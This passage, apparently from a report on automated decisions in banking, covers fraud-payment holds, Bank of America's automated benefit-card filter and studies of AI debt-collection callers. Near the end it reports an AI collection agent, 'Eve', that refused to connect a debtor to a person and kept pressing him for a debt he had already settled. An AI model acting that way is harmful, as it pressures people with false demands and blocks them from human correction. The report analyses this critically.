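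All this depends on bank staff talking to the customer. The FCA thinks a bank will probably need staff customers can reach in real time, by phone or in a branch. An employee can ask the customer how she found the builder, whether the account details arrived by email and whether anyone told her to keep the payment secret. The minister who announced the change hoped it would help banks to "break the fraudster's spell", as quoted in EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

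Firms told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. The regulator confirmed that staff are allowed to use a payment delay to talk the victim out of paying. An automatic refusal after ten seconds leaves staff no chance to do this. But the fraudster may have coached the victim on what to say when the bank calls, so an employee who only reads out a list of questions may learn nothing.

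The receiving bank can sometimes take extra time too. The FCA considers that the bank isn't liable for crediting money late if paying it out would break the laws against money laundering or terrorist financing. The same applies if the bank's nominated officer, the employee who assesses suspicions of these crimes, can't reach a conclusion in time for reasons outside the bank's control.

The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) points out that the rule doesn't oblige banks to delay any payment. Whether a bank uses the rule will depend partly on what the bank could lose.

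### Who pays for a scam

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required a scheme for Faster Payments, the UK's system for quick transfers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes draft SI The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A parallel requirement covers CHAPS, which handles large payments such as house purchases, according to Foot Anstey's *Payment Delays* (2024). The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The FCA told bank chief executives that this was meant to give both a reason to prevent fraud.

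The split makes human review easier to justify. Suppose a flagged payment of £4,000 has a 3% chance of being a scam. The expected loss is £120, of which the sending bank bears half, £60. If an analyst costs £30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs £5, so it is worth doing as long as the analyst usually spots the fraud. For a payment of £100, the bank's expected loss is £1.50. On these invented figures, even a perfect review pays for itself only on payments above about £330. A bank that followed this arithmetic would have staff review large payments and leave small ones to software, even though some small payments matter a great deal to the people making them.

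Banks in the EU have had less to lose. Credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area came to €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% in a year, and customers bore about 85% of the losses, according to a consultant's summary in The Paypers of a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. If payment firms bear the remaining 15%, their expected loss on a flagged payment of €4,000 is about €18.

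The new EU law would change this, though less than the UK scheme did. A consumer would be entitled to a full refund if the fraudster had pretended to be her bank, provided she told the bank promptly and reported the fraud to the police. The bank could refuse if it proved that she had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The right would not cover romance scams, investment scams or calls from fake police officers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

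The compromise text from the Council of the EU also covers some of the scams that the refund leaves out. If a bank had good reasons to suspect a payment and failed to suspend it, the customer would not bear the loss unless she had acted fraudulently. The bank would have to prove that it had followed the rule. Banks may well respond by refusing more payments, although the text forbids them to refuse a valid payment without a legal reason.

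The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to vote on 14 December. The Paypers reports that the main refund rules are unlikely to apply before November 2028, even if Parliament approves the law.

### Money lost and money held up

A bank can correct a wrongful hold within days by sending the payment, whereas stolen money may never come back. This is a good reason to hold a large payment when there are real grounds for suspicion, but a weaker reason to hold thousands of payments because of a fraud score alone.

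The illustrative thresholds show why. Suppose the average fraud takes €2,000. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one prevents another €80,000 of losses but stops 4,000 more genuine payments, which is worthwhile if each wrongful stop does less than €20 of harm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents another €40,000 but stops 15,000 more genuine payments, so it is worthwhile only if each does less than about €2.70 of harm. A phone call and half an hour's worry probably do a customer more harm than that.

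Averages also hide the customers whom mistaken blocks hurt most. Many customers can wait three days for a transfer, but someone sending the last of her money to a landlord may not be able to. Bank of America's automated fraud filter for benefit cards showed how badly a mistaken block can hurt people who have nothing else to live on. An official told Bloomberg that the European Banking Authority is also worried about false positives in AI fraud detection, in a report that The Business Times ran as *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

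Under the FCA's guidance, a UK bank that delays a payment must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late credit card fee, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. If the builder gave her slot to someone else, she would probably have to bear the cost herself. The sending bank loses half the money if it releases a scam payment. Together, these rules give it an incentive to hold payments, especially large ones.

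The balance therefore depends on how quickly staff review a held payment. A bank that holds £4,000 on a Friday evening and rings the customer within ten minutes has caused her little trouble. If the fraud team doesn't open the case until Monday afternoon, she has spent the weekend without the money and the builder may have stopped work. A bank that wants to hold payments around the clock needs staff on duty at all times who can release them.

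Banks should also keep records so they can tell whether their holds are working. The FCA expects them to record the reason for each delay, its length, the amount, whether the payment eventually went through and whether they had identified the customer as vulnerable. It planned to collect this data through its ordinary supervision before consulting on a permanent system. The share of held payments that a bank eventually completes is a useful first measure of false alarms, though it will include some scams in which the victim insisted on paying. If the bank ends up sending the money in 97 out of 100 holds, and the typical customer waited two days, it needs a higher threshold for holding payments or more people on the phones.

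## Bank of America's automated fraud filter for benefit cards

During the pandemic, some unemployed Americans told Bank of America that somebody had stolen money from them, and an automated filter treated them as suspected fraudsters. The bank no longer investigated the reports that the filter flagged, and it cut these customers off from their benefits for months. They had great trouble reaching anyone who could correct a mistake. By comparison, a UK bank that delays a suspicious payment has at most four business days to decide what to do with it.

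Two US regulators penalised the bank in July 2022. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, gives the fuller account. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### From investigation to filter

The bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid debit cards. The states decided who qualified and sent the money, while the bank issued the cards and ran the accounts. In California, the cards at first had a magnetic stripe but no chip, according to *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in a lawsuit by cardholders. A criminal who copies the stripe and learns the PIN can make a duplicate card and use it at a cash machine.

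A customer who spotted such a withdrawal could file a notice of error, a report of a problem with an electronic payment. Until late September 2020, bank staff might compare the withdrawal's location with the customer's home and habits, check camera footage if the bank owned the machine, or contact the customer. Reports surged that summer, and the bank switched to the filter on 28 September.

The filter checked each report of an unauthorised payment against three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused a refund and froze the account. The first indicator covered any disputed transaction made with a PIN. Cash withdrawals need a PIN, so the bank rejected every Californian's report of a theft at a cash machine.

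Freezing a customer's account did more damage than refusing the claim. Customers couldn't use the money left on the card, and the bank wouldn't accept new benefit payments into the account, so somebody who reported $200 missing could lose their whole income. Some customers missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

The managers who approved the filter were in command of it, but nobody was in the loop for individual reports. The managers had reason to expect mistakes, because an internal presentation that September stated that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank kept using the filter until 8 June 2021, when a federal court stopped it with a preliminary injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021). By then, the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports,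 according to the CFPB.

An investigator who distrusted everyone who disputed a PIN withdrawal might have mishandled a few hundred cases before a colleague noticed, but the filter repeated that mistake across the country. The bank also ran the filter on old reports from California and took back refunds on more than 11,000 reports that its staff had already investigated and paid. It relied only on the filter to overturn its investigators' decisions, though some of the money may well have gone to criminals. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

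### What an investigation has to do

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, known as Regulation E, give a bank ten business days to investigate a reported error, decide whether it happened and tell the customer. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed sum to the account within those ten business days. The limit rises to 90 days for some transactions, such as debit card purchases in a shop, but not for cash machine transactions.

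The bank must investigate in good faith and, at a minimum, review its own records. If it refuses a refund, it must be able to prove that the customer authorised the payment or is liable for it under the Act. An instant automated refusal meets the deadline but skips the investigation that the deadline is for. In some cases the bank also missed the deadlines.

The bank's standard refusal letter in effect shifted the burden of proof to customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, the bank told customers in the letter that it suspected fraud and had closed their claim. They could ask for reconsideration, and the bank would then ask them for information and documents.

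A flag can't replace the investigation because it doesn't separate honest customers from dishonest ones. Suppose two customers each report that $1,000 was stolen at a cash machine. A criminal copied the first customer's card, while the second withdrew the money herself and hopes the bank will pay her again. Both withdrawals used the right PIN, so both reports trigger the first indicator. The filter didn't consider camera footage, which might show a stranger in one case and the cardholder in the other, or the location of the withdrawal, which might be 300 miles from the customer's home.

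The filter flagged every such report, so if 40 of every 100 were false, 40 of every 100 flagged reports would be false too. A correct PIN is a fair reason to look harder at a report, since strangers aren't supposed to know it. The bank could have used the flag to decide which reports needed its most experienced investigators, but it still had to find out what had happened in each case before refusing to pay.

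### Trying to reach a person

In its refusal letter, the bank promised customers an appeal, but they first had to get through to somebody. The CFPB's findings show what cardholders in California faced at the time.

| Where the customer turned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bank's website or a branch | Neither accepted reports of theft |
| Main phone line for prepaid cards | Open day and night, but staff had to transfer the call to the claims line |
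| Claims line | Average wait of nearly two hours in May and June 2020, and over an hour that autumn; closed on Sundays |
| State benefits agency | Answered and resolved 1% of calls in August 2020 |
| Politician, legal aid group, lawyer or journalist | The bank could make an exception if a hardship complaint reached its executives |

Until September 2020, fewer than 300 contractors staffed the claims line for the whole country. Some customers spent hours a day on hold over several weeks, and then the call dropped or an agent gave them wrong information. Agents told some people that the state had frozen their accounts, when the bank had. The bank's refusal letters in California didn't mention the freeze. From December it sent a separate letter a few days after freezing an account, though not to everyone.

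To unfreeze an account, a Californian generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department rather than to the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. The bank met the department dozens of times that summer but didn't tell it about the filter before switching it on, so the department couldn't prepare for the people the bank would send to it.

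The appeal route failed partly because of the filter. Customers who were wrongly refused had reason to call the bank, and those whose accounts were frozen had reason to call the state, so phone calls replaced the work the bank had saved on investigations. Customers with help from a lawyer or journalist had a better chance of a successful appeal, but they weren't necessarily the ones most in need.

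On 18 March 2021 the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped customers from spending, but they could lift it by verifying their identity directly with the bank. This was an improvement, but it didn't get back the stolen money, because the bank kept rejecting the fraud reports until June.

### The fraud the bank was facing

American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that Bank of America has called COVID-era unemployment fraud "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". The bank told Banking Dive that it had issued more than $250 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits to over 14 million people. In 2020 it told California's legislators that thieves had taken more than $2 billion from the state's unemployment fund, and it flagged 640,000 accounts there as suspicious.

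According to the bank, impostors obtained benefits, spent the money on the card, and then reported their own spending as theft to get a refund. ABC7 News quotes the bank's warning that reopening rejected claims would put "staggering amounts of money" back into criminals' hands, though the bank also admitted that it had turned down many legitimate cardholders. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that a significant number of criminals filed false reports.

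The ten-day rule made false reports expensive. If the bank couldn't finish an investigation in time, it had to credit the money provisionally, and a criminal could spend it before staff found that the report was false. If, for example, 40 of 100 reports of $1,000 each are false, crediting them all puts $40,000 at risk. Rejecting them all protects that $40,000 but keeps $60,000 from 60 victims, who also lose access to the rest of their money when their accounts are frozen. The bank's argument would be stronger if nearly all the reports were false, but the law would still have required it to look for the few genuine ones.

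Much of the fraud also began before anyone reported a theft, when states approved benefits for people who weren't entitled to them. An identity check catches impostors more directly than a rule about PINs. The bank introduced one with its blocks in March 2021. It could probably have spared many honest customers by starting with that check.

The volume of reports may also have been manageable. The filter wrongly rejected 188,000 reports, or about 5,200 a week. If each took an hour to investigate, 130 full-time staff could have handled them. The bank would have needed more people to investigate the false reports, and hiring and training them during a pandemic would have been hard. But even 1,000 investigators, at an assumed $30 an hour, would have cost about $43 million over the 36 weeks the filter ran, less than a fifth of the penalties the bank later paid.

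### Penalties, refunds and lawsuits

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and ordered it to compensate customers and improve its risk management (OCC, 2022). Payments to customers under the OCC's order counted towards what the bank owed them under the CFPB's order.

The bank had to repay the stolen money it had wrongly refused to refund, and add a lump sum for the harm customers suffered while they couldn't use their accounts. Customers who had lost more could seek further compensation by sending evidence to an independent administrator. The bank didn't have to compensate people whom a state found should never have qualified for benefits. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* puts the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

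The CFPB ordered Bank of America not to reject a benefit cardholder's report, or freeze the account, solely because of a fraud filter. Staff can still use the filter's flags as long as they consider the other relevant information. The order also requires the bank to let Californian cardholders try to verify their identity directly with the bank, including at branches.

The OCC has since ended its cease-and-desist order, according to Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026). *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) confirms that this was the order about benefit cards. The OCC (2026) explains that it ends an order when a bank has complied, but also when the outstanding requirements have become outdated or it has moved them into a new action, so the termination alone doesn't prove that the bank fixed everything.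 The $125 million penalty was a separate action. The CFPB's order is due to run until at least July 2027, and the agency's case page listed no termination in June 2026.

The bank is still fighting cardholders in court. It argued in March 2026 that cardholders had already received full compensation for their claims, and in June that new evidence of benefits fraud made a class action impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge sent most of the case, brought on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians, to trial. The cardholders can seek triple damages and punitive damages there, though a jury could still side with the bank. On punitive damages, the judge found "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank had acted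 with malice or oppression, in a passage quoted by the cardholders' own lawyers in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*.

### What a more accurate filter would have changed

The filter was a simple set of rules, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how often a modern machine-learning model would err. A model could weigh the location of a withdrawal, the customer's past spending and the timing of the report, and would probably distinguish many victims from criminals. But if it wrongly rejected only 2% of 200,000 genuine reports, 4,000 people would need a person to correct the mistake.

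A similar case at U.S. Bank suggests that this matters even when the rules for freezing accounts aren't at issue. In the summer of 2020, the bank adopted new criteria for freezing unemployment benefit cards. In its order *U.S. Bank National Association*, the CFPB faulted the bank for failing to give eligible customers an adequate way to verify their identity and get their benefits back promptly. U.S. Bank paid a $15 million penalty and compensated customers, and the CFPB (2025) ended the order early.

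A better model could even make appeals harder. Anyone who learned that Bank of America's filter rejected every disputed PIN withdrawal could see why it caught innocent people. A score built from hundreds of details is much harder to challenge, because the customer may never find out which detail counted against her. She therefore depends even more on reaching an employee who can review the withdrawal afresh and refund the money.

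## AI and human callers in debt collection

In debt collection the lender makes the call, and many borrowers would rather not speak to anyone, unlike the Bank of America cardholders who waited for hours to reach a person. Some lenders have used AI for these calls for years, partly because each additional automated call costs almost nothing.

To decide whether to use AI for debt collection calls, a bank needs to know whether AI collects more money than people do, whether borrowers feel understood, and whether the calls treat them well. A call can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a caller can collect a debt by frightening a borrower into paying with her rent money, and a sympathetic caller may make her feel better without offering a plan she can afford.

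### Two experiments at a Chinese lender

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed financial evidence. It covers more than 22 million overdue debts at an online lender in China with about 10 million active users. The debts entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022, and the study tracks each one for at least a year. The borrowers were 27 years old on average, and the average overdue amount was 1,128 yuan, about $160.

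Borrowers could easily tell that the lender's AI caller had a synthetic voice. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the overdue amount and usually asked her to pay within two hours. It then sorted her answer into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or being unable to pay, and gave a matching reply. A borrower who asked for more time got until the end of the day. If she was short of money, the AI might suggest that she borrow from family or friends. It also warned of late fees, a worse credit record and more phone calls. Human callers said much the same things but could depart from their templates.

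The lender started calling on the second day after a missed payment, and its rules for assigning debts to callers made two comparisons possible.

*The 300-yuan comparison* uses small debts. When a borrower had 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, the lender almost always left the debt with the AI permanently. It passed larger debts to people by day 6 at the latest. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is hardly different from one who owes 301, so the economists compared debts just below the cutoff with debts just above it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The method works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff, and the economists found no change there in the five loan and borrower characteristics they checked.

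*The randomised experiment* covers larger debts. Each month the lender picked a random tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. It randomly assigned half of them to be called by the AI until day 5 and by people from day 6. People called the other half from the start.

The economists measured the share of the overdue sum that the lender recovered, counting later payments as worth slightly less. A gap of 9 points means the AI collected 9 yuan less per 100 yuan overdue.

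| Time since the missed payment | Human lead when AI kept the debt (around 300 yuan) | Human lead when people replaced AI on day 6 (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| Day 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| Day 360 | about 5 points | 0.7 points |

The estimated advantage of human callers on small debts is probably too low for the first few days, because the AI also made some of the early calls about debts just above the cutoff. The advantage shrank after the first month partly because human callers called less while the AI kept calling.

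In the randomised experiment, human callers had recovered about 50% of the overdue money by day 5 and the AI about 38%, a gap of 12 percentage points. After human callers took over the AI's cases, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and barely changed after day 30. On an overdue payment of 1,000 yuan, four days of AI calls left the lender about 7 yuan worse off a year later. The loss is small, but it is odd that human callers did not make it up in nearly a year.

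The effect on later instalments may have cost the lender more. Of the borrowers called only by people, 60% were late with their next monthly payment. Borrowers the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to be late with that payment, and still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. For every 1,000 borrowers the AI had called first, the lender would have had to chase roughly 10 to 20 extra late payments each month.

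Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does this kind of damage. They looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, when calls work less well, or from a caller who had joined in the past four months. These borrowers also paid less at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, but the gap closed within days. This suggests that the damage is particular to AI, though the test is mild, because even the newest human callers did far better than the AI. Everyone in the experiment had also dealt with a human caller the first time they fell behind, so some may have concluded from the switch to a machine that the lender no longer took them seriously.

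### What the AI saved in wages

An AI that collects less could still be worth using if it is cheap enough. In the first ten days, the lender paid human callers a fixed rate of about 1.16 yuan per minute on the phone, plus about half a percent of what they collected. After the economists subtracted wages, the human lead on debts of around 300 yuan was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, human callers still led by about 0.4 points after a year, counted by value.

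This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and the cost of developing the AI. Either could change the result, because the lead is only 0.4 points. A lender in a country with higher wages would save more with each automated call.

The evidence is mixed on which borrowers a lender should leave to the AI. On small debts, the AI's long-run shortfall was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed little more than a reminder. The AI did much worse with borrowers with poor scores, who needed more persuasion. This seems to favour automated calls to borrowers with good scores, but in the randomised experiment those borrowers showed the largest lasting loss after an early AI call. A lender that sent its best customers to the AI might therefore save on wages but damage the relationships it most wants to keep.

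### Why a promise to a machine may bind less

To find out where the AI went wrong, the economists examined the first call that each borrower answered on day 2. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a person within ten seconds as on the AI. But the AI's calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half a minute less than human calls at the same time of day. Human calls also varied more in length, perhaps because human callers could deal with complications.

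The biggest difference was in promises to pay. About 44% of borrowers promised the AI that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human caller. Among borrowers who made a promise, those who made it to a human caller were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day.

The AI recorded only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also recorded promises to pay by the end of the next day, which inflates the human total. The difference should also have lowered the share of promises to human callers that were kept on the day of the call, since some of those borrowers meant to pay the next day. Even so, borrowers who made promises to human callers were more likely to pay that day than those who made promises to the AI.

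Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine carries less moral weight than a promise to a person. Earlier experiments found that people dislike breaking promises, and that they are less uncomfortable behaving badly towards a machine than towards a person. When a borrower says she'll pay tonight and a recorded voice replies "your promise has been noted", she may feel more as if she has filled in an online form than given her word to somebody.

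The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Borrowers who promised a human caller they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human caller and made no promise. The difference with the AI was 13 points. But borrowers chose whether to promise, and skilled callers may have obtained promises from people who were more able to pay. The lender also let human callers keep a case for an extra day if they obtained a promise, so borrowers might have expected the same person to call back about the money.

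Human callers were also more persistent. The AI waited about 13 minutes longer between calls than a typical human caller, and the economists estimate that this delay explains 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on day 2.

### How far the result still applies

The AI callers in these experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and matched borrowers' answers to prepared replies. The experiments therefore can't show how well a voice agent built on a current language model would do.

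The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study, mainly to improve how well it recognised and understood speech. The best run of upgrades, in 2021, raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 points. This gain had largely disappeared by the end of day 6, because the better AI had already collected the debts that were easiest to collect and left harder cases for people. The economists found no sign that the upgrades reduced the lasting damage.

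Modern voice agents can do much better at other tasks. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The AI interviewed more consistently but still responded to what each applicant said. However, applicants have good reason to cooperate because they want the interview to go well, while a borrower on a collection call has to give up money she may need for something else.

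A more natural voice may not help if borrowers know that it belongs to a machine. Choi and colleagues describe an experiment from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) in which AI callers offered customers an attractive loan renewal. The AI was as successful as proficient human callers when it didn't reveal what it was. When it said that it was an AI before starting the sales pitch, its success rate fell by 80%. Customers also rated the AI as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it identified itself.

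People have had years to get used to talking to AI since then, so the effect may well be smaller now. But Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires firms to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. If borrowers care mainly about who is calling, a lender that complies may lose much of the benefit of a better voice. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can no longer tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them, including the humans.

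### Letting an algorithm choose whom to call

AI can help collect debts by choosing which borrowers people should call. Zhou's trial registration, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (2024), describes an experiment that a Dutch collection agency ran with 7,839 borrowers between June 2020 and January 2021. Collection officers decided which of 3,885 borrowers to call, and an algorithm decided for the other 3,954. The same human team called both groups. The algorithm's choices led to higher repayment with fewer calls.

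The Dutch agency automated a task that involves comparing thousands of files and left persuasion to people, whereas in the Chinese arrangement software held some of the conversations. The borrowers may have benefited too, since the agency disturbed them less often.

The algorithm also depended on human collectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports that the algorithm found useful signals in the notes collectors had written. These notes could record, for example, that a borrower had just changed jobs or disputed the bill. Replacing human callers might therefore leave an agency's algorithm with less to learn from.

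The agency designed and ran the trial itself, and Zhou registered it more than three years after it ended, so the registration does not protect against selective reporting. Choosing whom to call may also matter less elsewhere. In the Chinese lender's own research, skill at picking cases appeared to explain only a small part of its callers' performance.

### Whether borrowers feel understood

Borrowers who have fallen behind on payments may find a call from a person comforting or humiliating. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) found evidence of both reactions. Between August and October 2025, 3,514 people in several European countries read the script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice. About half read a script with a human assistant, and the rest read one with an AI. In both scripts, the borrower agreed to the same instalment plan.

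The participants then rated the call. The percentages below are the authors' estimates after adjusting for age, gender and country.

| Reaction to the call | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Felt empathy | 79% | 75% |
| Considered it fair | 90% | 87% |
| Considered it efficient | 89% | 91% |
| Trusted the information | 85% | 84% |
| Felt judged | 19% | 11% |

The difference in trust was not statistically significant. The other differences were, but most were small. For empathy, for instance, the human assistant scored 4.08 on a five-point scale and the AI 3.97. The largest difference was in feeling judged, and it grew with age. People seem not to expect an AI to think less of them for being in debt. A lender that wants ashamed customers to get in touch may therefore have good reason to offer them a chatbot first, provided they can move on to a person.

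Reading about a call is much less stressful than receiving one, and participants needed no experience of debt collection. The scripts also differed in more than the label, since the one with the human assistant described a longer wait and more pauses. This could explain some of the AI's advantage in efficiency and perhaps some of the human's advantage in empathy. Two of the three authors work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin debt collector with a commercial interest in the results. Polish participants found the human much more empathetic, while French and Portuguese participants saw no significant difference in empathy.

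Other research suggests that better wording can't entirely close the gap. Goetze and colleagues cite two papers on this. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025), people rated an empathetic message much lower if they believed an AI had influenced it. In a study by Shen and colleagues (2024), participants empathised more with stories they attributed to people than with those they attributed to AI. A customer may therefore find "I'm sorry to hear about your husband" less comforting once she knows that software produced it.

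More recent evidence from actual customers comes from Nubank, a digital bank that began in Brazil and has more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), written by Nubank staff, reports on five AI agents built on large language models. The debt agent helps customers who have fallen behind on personal loans. It checks what they owe, works out offers with different numbers of instalments and guides them through the choice.

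Nubank tested new versions of its agents against earlier ones on real customers, and measured satisfaction with a *transactional net promoter score*. To get this score, a company asks customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service, then usually subtracts the share who give low ratings from the share who give high ones.

| What the agent handled | Gain over the earlier agent | Distance below expert staff |
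|---|---|---|
| Overdue personal loans | 40 points | 23.6 points |
| Card delivery | 37 points | 10 points |
| Credit limits | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Product questions | 12.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Card management | 38.3 points | 1.1 points |

The debt agent improved more than any of the others but was still the furthest behind expert staff. Its predecessor must have trailed them by more than 60 points. On these figures, a bank that replaced service staff with AI, as Commonwealth Bank and Klarna did before changing course, would disappoint the most customers in debt management.

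Gupta and colleagues describe debt as the hardest of the five areas because it combines several steps of financial calculation with a need for empathy. The score can't be used to tell which of the two made debt difficult. Nubank also didn't randomly assign customers to staff. Its AI agents pass conversations to people when they lack confidence or data, so staff probably handled more of the difficult ones. If so, the gap between staff and AI would be even wider on comparable cases.

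The Nubank paper doesn't report how much money was recovered, so it can't confirm or overturn the Chinese result. Nubank's customers had also contacted the bank for help, whereas the Chinese borrowers received calls they hadn't asked for. Together, the results suggest that AI has become much better at these conversations, but that customers still notice its limits most when discussing debt.

*Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a negotiating agent that aims both to recover money over the long term and to give the borrower a good experience. Another language model scored the borrower's experience. Five people checked a sample of 200 conversations, and nearly 73% of the model's scores were close to theirs. However, the five agreed only moderately with one another, and they were not the borrowers in the conversations.

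### Whether the calls treat borrowers well

A high recovery rate can be a bad sign if it depends on pressuring borrowers through other people. The Chinese lender asked every borrower to name two emergency contacts, typically parents or colleagues, who had no legal duty to repay the loan. Calling these contacts puts social pressure on the borrower, and until April 2022 human callers did it much more than the AI did. By day 4, the share of calls that went to emergency contacts was 19 percentage points higher for human callers than for the AI.

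The lender then stopped all such calls before day 5, and human callers' lead over the AI in money collected through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Improvements in the AI may explain part of this, but people had probably collected more partly because they were willing to embarrass borrowers in front of their families. A bank that aimed only to match its human callers' results could end up training an AI to embarrass borrowers too.

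The AI put pressure on borrowers in a different way, by continuing to call often, since each call cost almost nothing. On day 2 it rang each borrower nearly five times on average, compared with about six times for human callers, though most of these calls went unanswered. People called much less as the months passed, but a year later the AI was still ringing borrowers almost twice a day, which added up to several hundred calls over a debt of about $42.

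American rules presume that a collector is harassing anyone it calls more than seven times in seven days, according to Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues. At the Chinese lender, both AI and human callers would typically have passed that number by the end of the second day of calls. A pre-set limit suits this problem well because software can count calls and block the eighth without understanding the borrower's circumstances.

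The caller's words are harder to control. Under Thai law, a collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor may ask only how to contact the debtor, and must not reveal the debt. Once the debtor is on the line, the collector must state its name, the creditor's name and the amount. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, who work for the Thai company Amity, built a voice agent that can only choose what to say from a catalogue the lender has approved. In one typical procedure, the catalogue has 57 entries. Compliance staff can therefore read every sentence the agent could say. This is human-in-command oversight, and it prevents the agent from improvising threats or false promises.

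The agent can still say an approved sentence to the wrong person. The developers trained a small language model on 2,506 generated conversations and tested it on 43 simulated calls. It handled 40 correctly, up from 15 before training. A larger model, too big for the hardware that clients were expected to have, handled 37 without special training. But the developers had written the training material and the tests from the same set of rules. An audit found 11 defects in the rules and the material derived from them, three of which the tests had missed. Because of one defect the tests did catch, about 1% of the generated conversations revealed the balance to a caller whose identity nobody had checked, which the Thai law forbids.

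Only 8 of the 35 rules in the typical procedure were in a form that software could check, and the developers tested the agent on text from simulated callers. They note that following their specification isn't the same as obeying the law. Restricting the agent to approved sentences also limits kind replies, not just cruel ones. If a borrower mentions that her husband died last week, the agent can only reply with the closest sentence on the list, however well or badly it fits.

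AI can also monitor human collectors. John McNamara, a former CFPB official who now works for a company that sells collection software, explains in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection* (2026) that agencies used to review only a small share of their conversations with borrowers. He says AI can now examine almost all of them for problems such as an aggressive tone. He considers it riskier to let AI talk to borrowers, especially if it doesn't recognize the legal significance of what they say.

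A borrower who says she has already paid, for example, is disputing the debt, but the Chinese lender's AI asked her to check her account. If it couldn't classify an answer, perhaps because the borrower was shouting, it ended the call. Both would have been good times to transfer the call to a person.

Debtors can struggle to correct a mistake when an AI agent won't transfer them to a person, as in a case WIRED reported in 2026 and Futurism retold. "Eve", an AI agent working for the American collector ProCollect, called a man named Ben about $266 from a dispute with a former landlord. He had already settled it, but Eve asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer and refused to connect him to a person. Ben reached an employee only after steering the agent into absurd role play for several minutes, and the employee confirmed that he owed nothing.

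## Commonwealth Bank and Klarna replace service staff and change course

Ben eventually reached an employee because ProCollect still had one to take his call. A bank that gives its service work to AI has to decide how many service staff to keep, and in 2025 two lenders publicly changed their minds about this. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced that a voice bot had made 45 call-centre jobs unnecessary, then kept the jobs because calls had gone up. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, began recruiting service staff again after its chief executive decided he had focused too much on cost.

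### How Commonwealth Bank miscounted its calls

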